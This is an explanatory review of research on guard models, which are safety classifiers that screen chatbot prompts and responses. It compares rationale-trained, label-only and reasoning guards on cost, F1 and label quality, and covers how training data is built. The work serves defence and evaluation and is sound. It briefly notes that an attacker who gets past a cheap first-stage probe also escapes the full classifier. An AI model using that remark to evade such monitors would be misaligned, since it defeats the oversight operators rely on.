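# Training safety classifiers on rationales while outputting only labels

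## What it means to train on reasons and output only labels

A guard model is a language model, or a smaller neural network, that classifies text by safety. It runs alongside a chatbot as a separate model and checks users' messages before the chatbot answers, or the chatbot's answers before they reach users. The operator decides what to do with flagged text. Most guard models learn from examples that people or larger models have labeled harmful or harmless. More recently, developers have also trained guard models on rationales, which are written reasons for each label. Some of these guards write out a rationale before every decision, which is slow. A smaller group of systems uses rationales only in training and outputs only labels in use. The open question about these systems is what the rationales add beyond the labels.

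### Prompts, responses and scores

Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) set the pattern for guards built on language models in *Llama Guard*. They fine-tuned Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of a set of about 14,000 annotated prompts and responses, and kept the rest for testing. They also separated two tasks that older moderation tools combined. Prompt classification determines whether the user's message is unsafe, and response classification does the same for the chatbot's reply. The two labels can differ, as in their example, where the question "How do you buy a tiger in America?" is safe but the reply "Go to the zoo, steal one" is unsafe and falls under criminal planning. Some later guards add a third label for whether the chatbot refused.

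Llama Guard outputs the word "safe" or "unsafe" and, for unsafe text, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The verdict is the first token (a word or piece of a word), so the probability that this token is "unsafe" serves as a score between 0 and 1. The operator chooses a threshold and flags everything that scores above it. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets more harmful text through.

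Suppose a guard, at some threshold, checks 1,000 prompts of which 100 are harmful:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are harmful, 80 out of 125, or 64%. Recall is the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless prompts that the guard flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%.

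Papers on guard models mostly report F1, which depends on the proportion of harmful prompts in the test set. If the same guard screens 10,000 prompts, again with 100 harmful ones, at the same recall and FPR, it raises 495 false alarms. Its precision drops to 14%, and its F1 falls from 0.71 to 0.24. Real traffic usually has a much smaller proportion of harmful prompts than a benchmark, so a benchmark F1 is a poor guide to how many false alarms an operator will face.

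### One prompt, three systems

A shopkeeper might ask, "My shop keeps losing stock. How do thieves get the security tags off clothes?" A thief with a cover story might ask the same thing. In *DT-Guard*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) argue that plain classifiers struggle with such cases because requests on one sensitive topic can come from curiosity, defense or a wish to exploit, and still be worded in much the same way. Suppose the annotators judged this prompt harmless.

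Developers usually train a guard by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of each token in a target text, given the input and the tokens before it. The systems below differ in what the target contains. The wording is illustrative, and the outputs shown assume the guard classifies the case correctly.

| System | Training target | Output in use |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on labels alone | "safe" | "safe" |
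| Explicit-reasoning guard | "The user reports thefts from their own shop. Knowing how tags come off would help in choosing better ones. The user asks for no help in stealing. Prompt: unharmful" | A newly written rationale, then "Prompt: unharmful" |
| Classifier trained on rationales, with label-only inference | For some examples a rationale and then the labels, for others just the labels: "Intent: Normal. Category: None. Safety: Safe" | "Intent: Normal. Category: None. Safety: Safe" |

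For a classifier trained on labels alone, the target for this example is a single word. That word doesn't indicate whether the example is harmless because a shopkeeper is asking or because the subject is clothes, so if the classifier learns the wrong reason, only other training examples can correct it.

The best-known explicit-reasoning guard is GuardReasoner. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) built its training set by giving OpenAI's GPT-4o each prompt and response with the correct labels and asking for the steps that lead to those labels. The set has 127,544 examples containing 460,659 reasoning steps. GuardReasoner learns to produce the steps and then the labels, and in use it writes new steps for every query.

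DT-Guard, from Ant Group, is an example of the last row. Its training targets include a label for the user's intent. "Normal" covers benign requests and safe responses, "Risky" covers unsafe content without any attack technique, and "Attack" covers unsafe prompts that use a jailbreak or another adversarial trick. In use, DT-Guard outputs only its three labels, so the rationale is what machine-learning researchers call privileged information, which is available for each example during training but not when the model is in use.

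A developer cannot get such a classifier simply by taking an explicit-reasoning guard and switching off the reasoning. Write x for the input, r for the rationale and y for the label. Training on the rationale followed by the label maximizes

log p(r, y | x) = log p(r | x) + log p(y | x, r).

The last term trains the model to predict the label given a finished rationale. Label-only inference needs p(y | x), the label given the input alone, and no term trains that directly. GuardReasoner-8B also generates about 260 tokens per query, while a label-only model for the same three tasks generates 17, so if the training targets have similar lengths, more than nine-tenths of the tokens the model learns to predict belong to the rationale. Developers therefore need another way to make the rationales improve label-only predictions. They have tried mixing the two kinds of target, giving the rationale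 to a teacher model instead of the student, replacing the rationale text with hidden computation, and retraining on hard cases.

Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, fine-tuned one Llama model in two ways on GuardReasoner's data, with the same optimizer and schedule. One version produces reasoning and then a verdict, and the other produces only the verdict. Because both start from the same base model, this is a much better comparison than one between finished products from different companies. But it compares a classifier trained on labels alone with a guard that reasons explicitly. Showing that rationales improve a label-only classifier requires comparing two models that both output only labels, with rationales included in training for only one of them.

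### What written reasoning costs

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) reports that GuardReasoner-8B took 4.4 seconds per query on one Nvidia H100 processor, while Llama Guard 3, Meta's label-only guard of the same size, took 0.11 seconds. *RealGuard* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for the same two models on batches of eight inputs. GuardReasoner's developers compared it with a label-only model they had trained on the same source datasets.

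| Measurement | With written reasons | Labels only | Ratio of times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sai and colleagues | 289.4 tokens, 4,407.8 ms | 3.67 tokens, 110.56 ms | 40 |
| Liu and colleagues, *RealGuard* | 285.2 tokens, 792 ms | 3.10 tokens, 29 ms | 27 |
| Liu and colleagues, *GuardReasoner* | 260.26 tokens, 35.77 ms | 17.09 tokens, 13.87 ms | 2.6 |

The token counts for written reasons agree, but the times differ widely. A language model processes its input in parallel but writes its output one token at a time, since each token depends on those before it. Sai and colleagues' figure works out at about 15 milliseconds per token, which is plausible for one query running alone. A time of 36 milliseconds for 260 tokens is not plausible for a single query on a model of this size. It makes sense if it measures throughput, where the serving software, vLLM, handles many queries at once and the total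 time is divided by the number of queries. If so, the ratio of 2.6 is closer to the difference in processor time, and the ratio of 40 is closer to the difference a waiting user would notice.

Na estimates that a 395-million-parameter classifier needs about a hundredth of the computation of a reasoning model three times its size. This estimate assumes that the reasoning model processes the whole input again for every reasoning token. Serving software normally stores the intermediate results for text it has already processed, so the real saving in computation should be a good deal smaller, though the reasoning model still takes time to generate its tokens.

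GuardReasoner did score better for its trouble. Sai and colleagues list an average F1 of 83.77 for it and 75.55 for Llama Guard 3, counting each benchmark equally. The gap is probably nearer ten points than eight. Their row for Llama Guard 3 on prompts appears to contain a copying slip, with two scores that belong, in the GuardReasoner paper, to a different benchmark and to the overall average. Either way the gap does not measure the value of reasons. GuardReasoner trained on the training portions of four datasets, among them WildGuard and ToxicChat, whose test portions are in the evaluation, and Llama Guard 3 came out of a different training process altogether. (The choice of average matters as well: GuardReasoner-8B's F1 on prompts is 84.40 with benchmarks weighted equally and 80.83 with them weighted by size.)

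Label-only inference has advantages besides speed. A program can read a few fixed fields directly, whereas a free-text answer may hit a length limit before it reaches the label. The operator also gets a score on which to set a threshold, as with Llama Guard. An explicit-reasoning guard assigns its label a probability too, but only after writing a rationale that usually already favors one side, and Na found that these scores cluster near 0 and 1.

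### Where the boundary lies

In label-only inference, the classifier outputs structured labels and no written reasoning. DT-Guard qualifies even though it outputs an intent label and a risk category as well as a safety label. The intent label comes from a fixed list and takes a token or two, though it could be called a one-word reason.

Other guards run hidden steps before they output labels. Sai and colleagues' CoLaGuard runs six latent steps, positions where the model computes with vectors instead of words. It writes no rationale, but it does more computation than a plain classifier.

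Systems that explain their labels on request are also hard to categorize. ThinkGuard gives its label first and can then explain it. In Liu and colleagues' timings for *RealGuard*, the 8B version of ThinkGuard took 38 milliseconds to return a label and another 1,453 to explain it. RealGuard itself leaves explanations to a separate small model that runs only when an auditor asks. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents LR-Guard, which can rebuild a reasoning trace afterwards and also lists the offending words or phrases in its routine output. A sensible rule is to count a system as label-only if it makes routine decisions without first generating an explanation. Even under this rule, LR-Guard is a borderline case because of its list of phrases.

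A guard can take its policy as an input whether or not it reasons in writing. Llama Guard's input contains the list of forbidden categories, which an operator can replace. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) describes a test in which Shieldstral, a three-billion-parameter guard, received the full moderation policy of the social network Bluesky as its instruction. Shieldstral returned a score for each of ten harm labels, and a post counted as safe if every score fell below 0.5.

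### Reasoning from a policy in use: gpt-oss-safeguard

OpenAI took the opposite course with gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models with 20 and 120 billion parameters. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), the model takes a written policy and a piece of content, reasons about how the policy applies, and outputs a conclusion along with the reasoning. A conventional classifier isn't given the policy and has to infer it from labeled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a forum for shop managers could allow the question about security tags and a site for teenagers could forbid it by changing one paragraph of the policy, without retraining the model. OpenAI has since published ready-made policies of this kind in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026).

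OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* shows how to make the model return a single character, 0 or 1. This output can look like label-only inference, but the model still reasons in a separate channel, and the guide advises leaving plenty of room for the reasoning tokens.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) states that a dedicated classifier trained on tens of thousands of carefully labeled examples "can still perform better" than gpt-oss-safeguard. The user guide makes a stronger claim, that classifiers trained on thousands of examples will "likely" do better on a given task. The report's scores do not test either claim, because they compare gpt-oss-safeguard only with OpenAI's other reasoning models.

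Outside evidence points the same way but isn't conclusive. *BELLS-O* (2026) reports detection rates on harmful chatbot outputs in eleven categories. Qwen3Guard-8B, a trained classifier from Alibaba's Qwen team, beat gpt-oss-safeguard-20b in ten of them when used on its strict setting. But those rates measure recall, so a guard that flagged everything would score 100%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user queries, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b narrowly beats GuardReasoner-8B, which was trained on that dataset's training portion, with an F1 of 79.9 to 78.8. On OpenAI's 2022 moderation set, gpt-oss-safeguard leads by 82.9 to 72.0, but there it was given OpenAI's internal policies, and the labels follow OpenAI's taxonomy.

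OpenAI recommends the reasoning approach where a harm is new or changing, where examples are scarce, or where speed matters less than an explanation. Its own products combine both kinds of system. For biology and self-harm, small label-only classifiers flag relevant content, and Safety Reasoner, the internal forerunner of gpt-oss-safeguard, reviews it. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning has taken as much as 16% of total computation in some recent launches. The small classifiers need high recall above all, because the reasoning model never reviews content they miss.

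## Deciding whether reasons are worth collecting

Rationales cost money to generate and take time to check, and a policy change can make old ones wrong. A developer should therefore first train a label-only classifier on the same examples, tuning it as carefully as any rationale-trained model it will later be compared with. If this baseline makes few mistakes, rationales can't improve it much. Otherwise, a rationale-trained model needs to score higher than the baseline for the rationales to be worth collecting.

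### Why older guards make a poor baseline

Papers on new guards often compare them with guards that other groups have published. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of rationales, because the older guards also differ in training data, definitions of harm and sometimes the base model. The apparent benefit of reasoning therefore depends on which older guard is the baseline. Liu and colleagues report that GuardReasoner-8B averages 84.09 F1 over prompts, responses and refusals, which is 20.84 points above Llama Guard 3, a guard built on the same Llama 3.1 model. More than half of that lead comes from detecting refusals, a label that Llama Guard 3 does not output. GuardReasoner-8B's lead over WildGuard, a label-only guard whose training set also supplies 68% of GuardReasoner's examples, is 2.13 points.

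DT-Guard shows the same problem on a smaller scale. The finished model beats Qwen3Guard-8B by 3.4 points on prompts, but the version that Liu and colleagues trained without intent labels or rationales was already 0.3 points ahead.

A developer's own baseline can mislead too. In the GuardReasoner paper, the one-billion-parameter model scored 74.71 when trained only on labels and 81.01 when trained with reasoning. At eight billion parameters, the scores were 67.48 and 83.34. A baseline that gets worse as the model grows is suspicious. The eight-billion-parameter baseline scored 87.65 on refusals when trained on WildGuard's data alone, but 56.57 when the developers added GuardReasoner's other three source datasets. Something was probably wrong with the setup, perhaps the refusal labels in the added datasets.

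### LeanGuard's same-base comparison

In June 2026 Na ran the comparison again with a stronger baseline. Na used 127,465 examples from GuardReasoner's public corpus, each with a rationale and labels for prompt harm, response harm and refusal. Na trained two language models with and without the rationale in the target text, and kept the rest of the training the same. Each run made one pass through the data, and Na repeated every run with three random seeds. The score is the average F1 over the three tasks, which count equally, with test sets weighted by size within each task.

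| Model | Parameters | Rationale, then labels | Labels only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.24 billion | 81.35 | 81.42 |
| T5-base | 220 million | 72.97 | 80.02 |
| ModernBERT-large | 395 million | – | 82.90 |

On Llama, the two versions differ by 0.07 points. Na reports a standard deviation between seeds of at most 0.4, so with three runs per version the difference is uncertain by up to about 0.9 points either way. Reasoning might still raise or lower the score by about a point, but these runs rule out the six-point gain reported in the GuardReasoner paper, which used the same base model. The two papers differ mainly in the baseline score, which was 74.71 in GuardReasoner and 81.42 in Na. Their scores for the reasoning version were close, at 81.01 and 81.35.

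T5 did much worse with reasoning. Na suspects exposure bias, which arises because a model is trained to predict each token from correct text but in use continues from its own text, including its mistakes. A model of this size may also write poor rationales and then base its labels on them. Na treats the T5 result only as supporting evidence.

The third model, Na's LeanGuard, is an encoder. It reads the whole input in both directions and passes the result to three small classification layers, so it cannot write a rationale, and the table has no rationale-writing version to compare it with. Its pretraining is also newer than the other two models'. LeanGuard's score shows that a small label-only classifier can reach this level, but it doesn't measure the effect of reasoning. The LeanGuard results are still useful for building a baseline. A longer training schedule raised the score to 83.37,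 a bigger change than reasoning made on Llama, and a quarter of the training data was enough to reach 81.43.

Na concludes that reasoning brings no measurable gain at either 1.24 billion or 3 billion parameters. The evidence is weaker at 3 billion, because Na did not train a label-only model of that size and only compared the released GuardReasoner-3B, which scored 82.50, with the encoder. One epoch may also be too little for a model that has to learn to write rationales. GuardReasoner-1B, which had an additional round of preference training, scored 82.05 under Na's scoring.

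### The label-noise test

Human annotators and labeling models make mistakes, and a guard that reasons might be less sensitive to them. Na tested how labeling errors affect label-only models by corrupting a random share of the training labels.

| Share of labels corrupted | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeanGuard | 83.04 | 82.16 | 81.54 | 80.56 |
| T5-base, labels only | 80.02 | 78.68 | 76.99 | 75.43 |

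LeanGuard lost about 0.8 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, while T5 lost about 1.6. (The 83.04 comes from a single seed, and 82.90 is the mean of three.) With 10% of its labels corrupted, LeanGuard still matched GuardReasoner-1B trained on clean labels.

Na did not train a reasoning guard on corrupted labels, so the test cannot show which kind of guard tolerates noise better. To compare them, Na relies on the argument that a guard which rarely revises its first verdict will keep the errors it has learned, and on a separate test in which the encoder caught more harmful text at a low false-positive rate. Random errors are also less damaging than those of real annotators, who tend to get the same kind of case wrong repeatedly. If annotators regularly mark questions about shop security as harmful, for example, the errors don't average out. The practical lesson is only that a modest amount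 of random label error is no reason to start collecting rationales.

### Rationales in training alone

Na's reasoning models also wrote rationales when classifying, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from using rationales only in training. A guard model's rationales may contain errors that lead it to the wrong label, and a classifier that outputs only labels avoids that risk.

Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) came closer to testing this in *Safety Through Reasoning*. They trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B on WildGuard's data, with rationales from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. One version learned from rationales on a random half of the examples and from labels alone on the rest, with a marker in the input to switch its reasoning on or off. They tested this version in both modes, on ordinary safety benchmarks and on custom policies it had not seen in training, and measured average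 F1.

| Training | Output in use | Safety benchmarks | Custom policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | Labels | 0.832 | 0.845 |
| Rationales on all examples | Rationale and labels | 0.841 | 0.878 |
| Rationales on half the examples | Labels | 0.847 | 0.855 |
| Rationales on half the examples | Rationale and labels | 0.846 | 0.868 |

For label-only inference, the relevant comparison is between the first and third rows. Including rationales in training added 1.5 points on the safety benchmarks and 1.0 on custom policies. Turning reasoning on at inference added nothing further on the safety benchmarks. This is evidence that rationales help in training, but it is weak. Sreedhar and colleagues measured spread by sampling each trained model's answers four times, which leaves out the variation between training runs. They also used one learning rate for all versions, which may have suited some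 training targets better than others.

### Information and computation

Na also gives a reason in principle why written reasoning should not help. Let X be the input, Y the correct label and R the rationale that the guard writes. The guard has only X to work from, so R tells a reader who already has X nothing more about Y:

I(Y; R | X) = 0.

Here *I* stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. A guard that reads the shopkeeper's question about security tags may write that the user reports thefts from their own shop, but that information is already in the prompt.

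Na concedes that this argument leaves out computation. The product of 47 and 86 adds no information to the two numbers, but most people need to write down intermediate steps to find it. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each token, so a rationale gives it extra steps and somewhere to keep partial results. Whether these help depends on how hard the decision is. Na argues that they don't help in moderation, partly on the basis of measurements suggesting that GuardReasoner's verdict is usually determined before it writes the rationale.

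Na also points out that one weighted sum of the encoder's outputs separates harmful from harmless inputs with an AUC of 0.926, meaning that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one about 93% of the time. If this figure comes from the encoder after training, as seems likely, it is weak evidence that the task is easy, because training pushes the encoder to produce outputs that a weighted sum can separate.

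The equation does not hold for rationales in the training data. GPT-4o wrote GuardReasoner's rationales after seeing the correct labels, so R depends on Y as well as X. This dependence alone adds no information, because the training set already contains the labels. Any gain has to come from what R reveals about F, the rule that connects inputs to labels. A yes-or-no label gives at most one bit of information about F per example, measured by I(F; Y | X). A rationale that names the deciding fact can give much more, because I(F; R | X, Y) has no such limit. However, GPT-4o never saw the annotators' rule. It supplied plausible reasons from its own general knowledge, and these help only to the extent that the annotators had similar reasons.

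On this account, rationales should help most when examples are scarce, since a model can learn a fairly simple rule from a hundred thousand labels alone. Sreedhar and colleagues trained reasoning models on random subsets of WildGuard's data. Average F1 was 0.746 with 500 examples, 0.828 with 2,500 and 0.840 with 5,000, after which more data hardly helped. The label-only model reached 0.832 with the full set of about 87,000 examples, the only size they tried for it. Because the reasoning models also wrote out their reasons in use, this comparison can't separate the effect of faster learning from that of extra computation. Training a label-only model on the same 5,000 examples would be an easy way to begin to separate them.

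### Reading a policy: LPG

If extra computation helps anywhere, it should help when a guard has to find the relevant rule in a long list. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) built a guard for this task on Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The guard reads a list of rules and the content to check, runs latent steps learned with the help of a teacher's written reasoning, and then outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated rules.

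The test set was DynaBench, whose examples have 13.8 rules on average and up to 91. Li and colleagues made it harder by shuffling the rules in half of the examples. They also deleted every violated rule from 30% of the unsafe examples, which changed the correct answer to safe.

| Version of the guard | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|
| No latent steps | 68.14% |
| Ten latent steps | 72.19% |
| Best result with more latent steps | 73.48% |
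| Written reasoning | 73.11% |

The percentages fit a test set of 543 examples and 370 correct answers with no latent steps, compared with 392 with ten. A difference of 22 examples between single training runs isn't conclusive. But accuracy rose further with more latent steps, and written reasoning gave about the same improvement, which makes a real effect more likely.

The four points are harder to interpret. LPG's training combines the usual loss on the verdict with several losses derived from rationales. Two of these require latent steps. One trains the steps to reproduce a summary of the teacher's reasoning, and the other matches the last step of each stage to the teacher's internal state. Two others could still apply to a model without latent steps. One matches the student's internal state to the teacher's at the point where the verdict begins, and the other trains the model to write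 out the full reasoning in a separate pass.

Li and colleagues do not say whether the zero-step model was trained with these two losses. They describe it as a direct-verdict guard fitted to the same data, which suggests training on verdicts alone, but they also present it as one end of a series in which only the number of latent steps varies. If it was trained with the losses, the four-point difference comes mostly from extra computation at inference and cannot be used to measure what rationales add to labels. If it was trained without them, the difference combines the effects of extra computation and extra supervision. Training the zero-step model both with and without the two losses would show how rationales affect a guard that outputs its verdict directly.

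### A decision procedure by task type

For every task, the developer first trains the label-only classifier at several learning rates and training lengths, repeats the best setting with at least three seeds, and reads the classifier's mistakes. The next step depends on the kind of decision the classifier has to make.

When the categories rarely change and labeled examples are plentiful, labels alone should be the default. Na found no gain from reasoning in this setting and Sreedhar and colleagues found a small one, so correcting labels and training longer are better first steps. Rationales are more worth collecting if only a few thousand examples exist.

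An operator who runs the chatbot's own model can also save compute by reusing that model's internal computation. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons. Their simplest classifiers were linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the main model's internal values and add almost no compute. The better probes did about as well as a separate classifier that uses 2% as much compute as the main model. A retrained copy of the main model's last layer did slightly better than a separate classifier that uses 25% as much.

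Cunningham and colleagues also found that using a probe or a retrained layer as a first filter for a full-size classifier cut the combined system's compute more than tenfold with little loss of accuracy. They did not test attacks designed against these classifiers, and an attacker who learns to get past the first filter also avoids the full-size classifier.

If the mistakes are mostly cases of disguised intent, like the shopkeeper's, intent labels are the first thing to try. They add little computation when the classifier runs and are much easier to check than a paragraph of reasoning. In DT-Guard's tests, where every version output only labels, average F1 was 0.851 with neither intent labels nor rationales and 0.856 with intent labels. Adding rationales to every example lowered it to 0.828, while concentrating them on borderline cases raised it to 0.860. Without repeated runs, that 0.004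 gain over intent labels alone could easily be chance.

A pilot is worth running before any large collection effort. The developer collects rationales for a few thousand difficult cases and trains three classifiers on the same examples: the first on safety labels alone, the second on safety and intent labels, and the third on both kinds of label plus rationales. All three output only labels. If the third doesn't beat the second by more than the variation between seeds, there is no reason to pay for more rationales.

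The case for reasoning is strongest when long policies are supplied with the input, but much of the benefit may disappear if the model outputs only labels. On custom policies, Sreedhar and colleagues' fully trained reasoning model scored 3.3 points higher than the label-only model, while the version that used rationales only in training scored 1.0 point higher. Nearly all of the reasoning model's advantage came from one benchmark, CoSA, whose policies can contradict the categories learned in training, for example by permitting slurs in a game.

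The developer should first find out whether the baseline's answers depend on the policy. Li and colleagues removed only the violated rules from unsafe examples and counted how often a guard changed its answer to safe. Qwen3-4B did so 64% of the time, and 82% with reasoning switched on. DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to follow custom policies, did so only 36% of the time. A guard that rarely changes its answer may need training on more varied policies before it needs rationales. Liu, Baldini and colleagues found in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* that guards such as Llama Guard overfit the policies they trained on, even though an operator can replace the policy in the input. They address this by altering the policies in various ways during training.

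If varied policies aren't enough, the developer can compare the label-only guard with one that runs latent steps and one that writes out its reasoning. Both alternatives need rationales for training, and those rationales should discuss the supplied rules. GuardReasoner-8B, whose training rationales discuss harm in general, reached 57.66% accuracy on the altered DynaBench, while Qwen3-4B, with no guard training, reached 63.05%.

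## Collecting and checking rationales and intent labels

Even a pilot on a few thousand examples needs rationales and intent labels that are consistent with each example's safety label. A larger model, called the teacher, usually writes both. The main difficulty is deciding what to do when the teacher's output conflicts with the existing safety label, because either may be wrong and some prompts have no clear answer.

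### From raw examples to a training set

The work goes in six steps:

1. Gather prompts and responses from existing safety datasets, leaving out anything that also appears in the test benchmarks.
2. Fix a schema, meaning the fields, their allowed values and their order.
3. Have the teacher fill in the schema for every example.
4. Compare the teacher's safety label with the original one.
5. Resolve the disagreements by repeated votes, human review or both.
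6. Balance the classes.

Liu and colleagues followed most of these steps on a large scale to build DT-Guard. They started with 1,918,565 examples from six areas: staged attacks on chatbots, jailbreaks, alignment data, toxicity, bias and domain-specific risks. Slightly under half were prompts and the rest were responses. GLM-5.1, a large language model from the Chinese company Z.ai, annotated the examples with four fields: a rationale, an intent label, one of nine risk categories, and a safety label of Safe, Unsafe or Borderline.

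Public datasets categorize harm differently, so combining them requires a common schema. For LPG's training set of 40,041 examples, Li and colleagues rewrote each dataset's categories as one-sentence rules, such as a ban on giving instructions for making illegal drugs. The rewriting also kept the guard from relying on any one dataset's phrasing.

Liu and colleagues then compared GLM-5.1's safety label with the one in the source dataset:

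| GLM-5.1's first label | Three further votes by GLM-5.1 | What happens to the example |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the original | None | Stays as it is |
| Different | All three support the change | An expert confirms the new label or discards the example |
| Different | Split two to one | Stays, relabeled Borderline |

Suppose a source dataset marks the shopkeeper's question about security tags as unsafe because it mentions thieves. If GLM-5.1 answers "Safe" four times in a row, an expert reviews the case. If one of the last three answers is "Unsafe", the question gets the label "Borderline" instead.

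The extra votes take little effort to collect, but they all come from one model, so they measure GLM-5.1's consistency and only indirectly the prompt's ambiguity. If GLM-5.1 picks the new label with probability 0.9, three independent votes still split 27% of the time (1 − 0.9³ − 0.1³). If GLM-5.1 makes the same mistake as the source dataset, the labels match and nobody reviews the example. The comparison also covers only the safety label, so when safety labels match, no step checks the intent label or the rationale. A developer should therefore have people read a random sample of these examples too.

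Relabeling can also leave an example with a rationale that supports its old label. GLM-5.1 wrote each rationale to support one safety label, and that label may change after a split vote. Liu and colleagues do not mention rewriting these rationales, although DT-Guard uses rationales most for Borderline examples.

| Stage | Examples | Share of raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | 1,918,565 | 100% |
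| After votes and expert review | 1,121,574 | 58.46% |
| After balancing | 811,897 | 42.32% |

The drop at the review stage is hard to explain. Under the published rules, an example leaves the dataset only when an expert rejects GLM-5.1's new label, so experts would have had to reject 796,991 labels. At one minute each, that would take more than 13,000 hours. Some other filter probably removed most of these examples. The rules also don't cover the case where all three votes return to the original label.

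Balancing removed another 309,677 examples. Liu and colleagues aimed for about 55% Safe, 40% Unsafe and 5% Borderline examples, and sampled by risk category so that common harms would not displace rare ones.

| Field | Value | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Safe | 450,000 | 55.43% |
| Safety | Unsafe | 317,134 | 39.06% |
| Safety | Borderline | 44,763 | 5.51% |
| Intent | Normal | 471,612 | 58.08% |
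| Intent | Risky | 329,313 | 40.56% |
| Intent | Attack | 10,972 | 1.35% |

The intents were not balanced, and only 1.35% of the examples carry the Attack label. Attack applies only to prompts, but even among those its share is 2.4%. A classifier that never output "Attack" could still get the intent right on more than 98% of the examples, so overall intent accuracy is nearly useless as a check. A developer should measure recall separately for each intent and collect more attack examples if the classifier misses attacks.

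### Showing the teacher the label

The developer also has to decide whether to show the teacher the existing label before it writes a rationale. Li and colleagues did, as GuardReasoner's developers had done. They gave their teacher for LPG, Qwen3-32B, the correct verdict and the numbers of the violated rules, and it had to justify them. They wanted to prevent what they call reasoning-label drift, where a teacher that reasons freely argues for "safe" on an example labeled "unsafe". A student trained on such an example learns a rationale that contradicts the verdict.

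*Paved with True Intents* (Ferrao, Müller-Hof et al., 2026) includes the full prompts for a teacher of this kind. The prompt states the label and instructs the teacher to "justify in your reasoning why this is the actual final harm label." The teacher must end on that label and may not mention in its rationale that it was given the answer. For borderline cases, the prompt suggests considering other interpretations. The annotators who chose the labels were six university students who had taken courses in natural language processing, but the prompt describes them as experts, which gives the teacher too much reason to defer to them.

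*Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), a paper on general text classification, describes a stricter prompt. This prompt also gives the teacher the label, but bans "yes", "no", "true", "false" and their synonyms from the rationale. A one-sided argument can still reveal the label to any model that reads it, even without those words.

A more serious problem is that a teacher may justify a wrong label as fluently as a right one. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports a test on science questions. The researchers replaced the correct answer in the teacher's input with a random wrong one, and the teacher concluded with that wrong answer 59.1% of the time. A teacher with no answer in its input chose it 15.9% of the time, about the rate expected from its ordinary errors. Nobody seems to have run this test on safety labels, but disputed prompts usually have plausible arguments for either label,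 so there is little reason to expect a better result.

Difficult prompts often have doubtful labels. Ferrao and colleagues had people relabel 1,275 difficult prompts from WildGuardMix, the source of most of GuardReasoner's training examples, and the new labels differed from the originals on 27.5% of them. The annotators often disagreed with each other, so the original labels were not always wrong. But a teacher model given those labels would have written confident justifications for about 350 that people later reversed.

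Showing the teacher the correct label matters much less on easy examples. *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026) compares rationales that four teachers wrote for persuasive images with and without seeing the correct label. The pairs scored about 92% on two measures of similarity in meaning. But such scores tend to be high for any two texts on the same topic, and the comparison includes only cases where the teacher found the correct label unaided, which leaves out the cases where seeing the label would change the rationale most.

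The alternative is to hide the label from the teacher and use it afterward as a filter. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes this approach for models that grade answers. The teacher sees only what the student will see, and the developer keeps a sample if its conclusion fits the label. The paper argues that a student can learn to reproduce a text only from information in its own input, so a rationale shaped by a label the student can't see is a poor target. DT-Guard's teacher apparently didn't see the label either, since comparing its labels with the originals would otherwise be pointless.

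Filtering by agreement removes many of the hard cases for which rationales are most useful. If the teacher agrees with the label on 95% of the easy examples and 60% of the hard ones, the filter drops 5% of the easy examples and 40% of the hard ones. Agreement is also a weak test of the rationale when there are only two possible labels, because a teacher that guesses will be right half the time. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* (2025) points out that a flawed rationale can end in the right answer and a plausible one in a wrong answer.

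When a rationale fails a check, a developer can drop the rationale but keep the example, which avoids losing the hard cases. In *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, Islam and Surdeanu (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and which words showed this, and also why it was unsafe and which words showed that. One of the two questions always had a false premise. They kept the listed words only if GPT-4o-mini accepted the true premise and rejected the false one. Otherwise, the prompt stayed in the training set with only its safety label.

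In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B write the best case for "safe", the best case for "unsafe" and a comparison of the two, without giving it the label. They added the correct verdict afterward. Because the comparison may favor the wrong side, they also trained the model to bring the comparison closer to the argument for the correct label.

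Their guard, ARBITER, writes out these arguments when it classifies. It beat a version trained without reasoning in eight of nine combinations of training and test data, but ARBITER's training also gave the verdict much more weight relative to the long reasoning text. With ordinary weighting, arguing both sides did worse than using no reasoning, again in eight of the nine. Islam and colleagues did not try the new weighting without reasoning, so the benefit may come from the weighting alone. When both versions used the new weighting, arguing both sides beat a single line of reasoning in seven of the nine.

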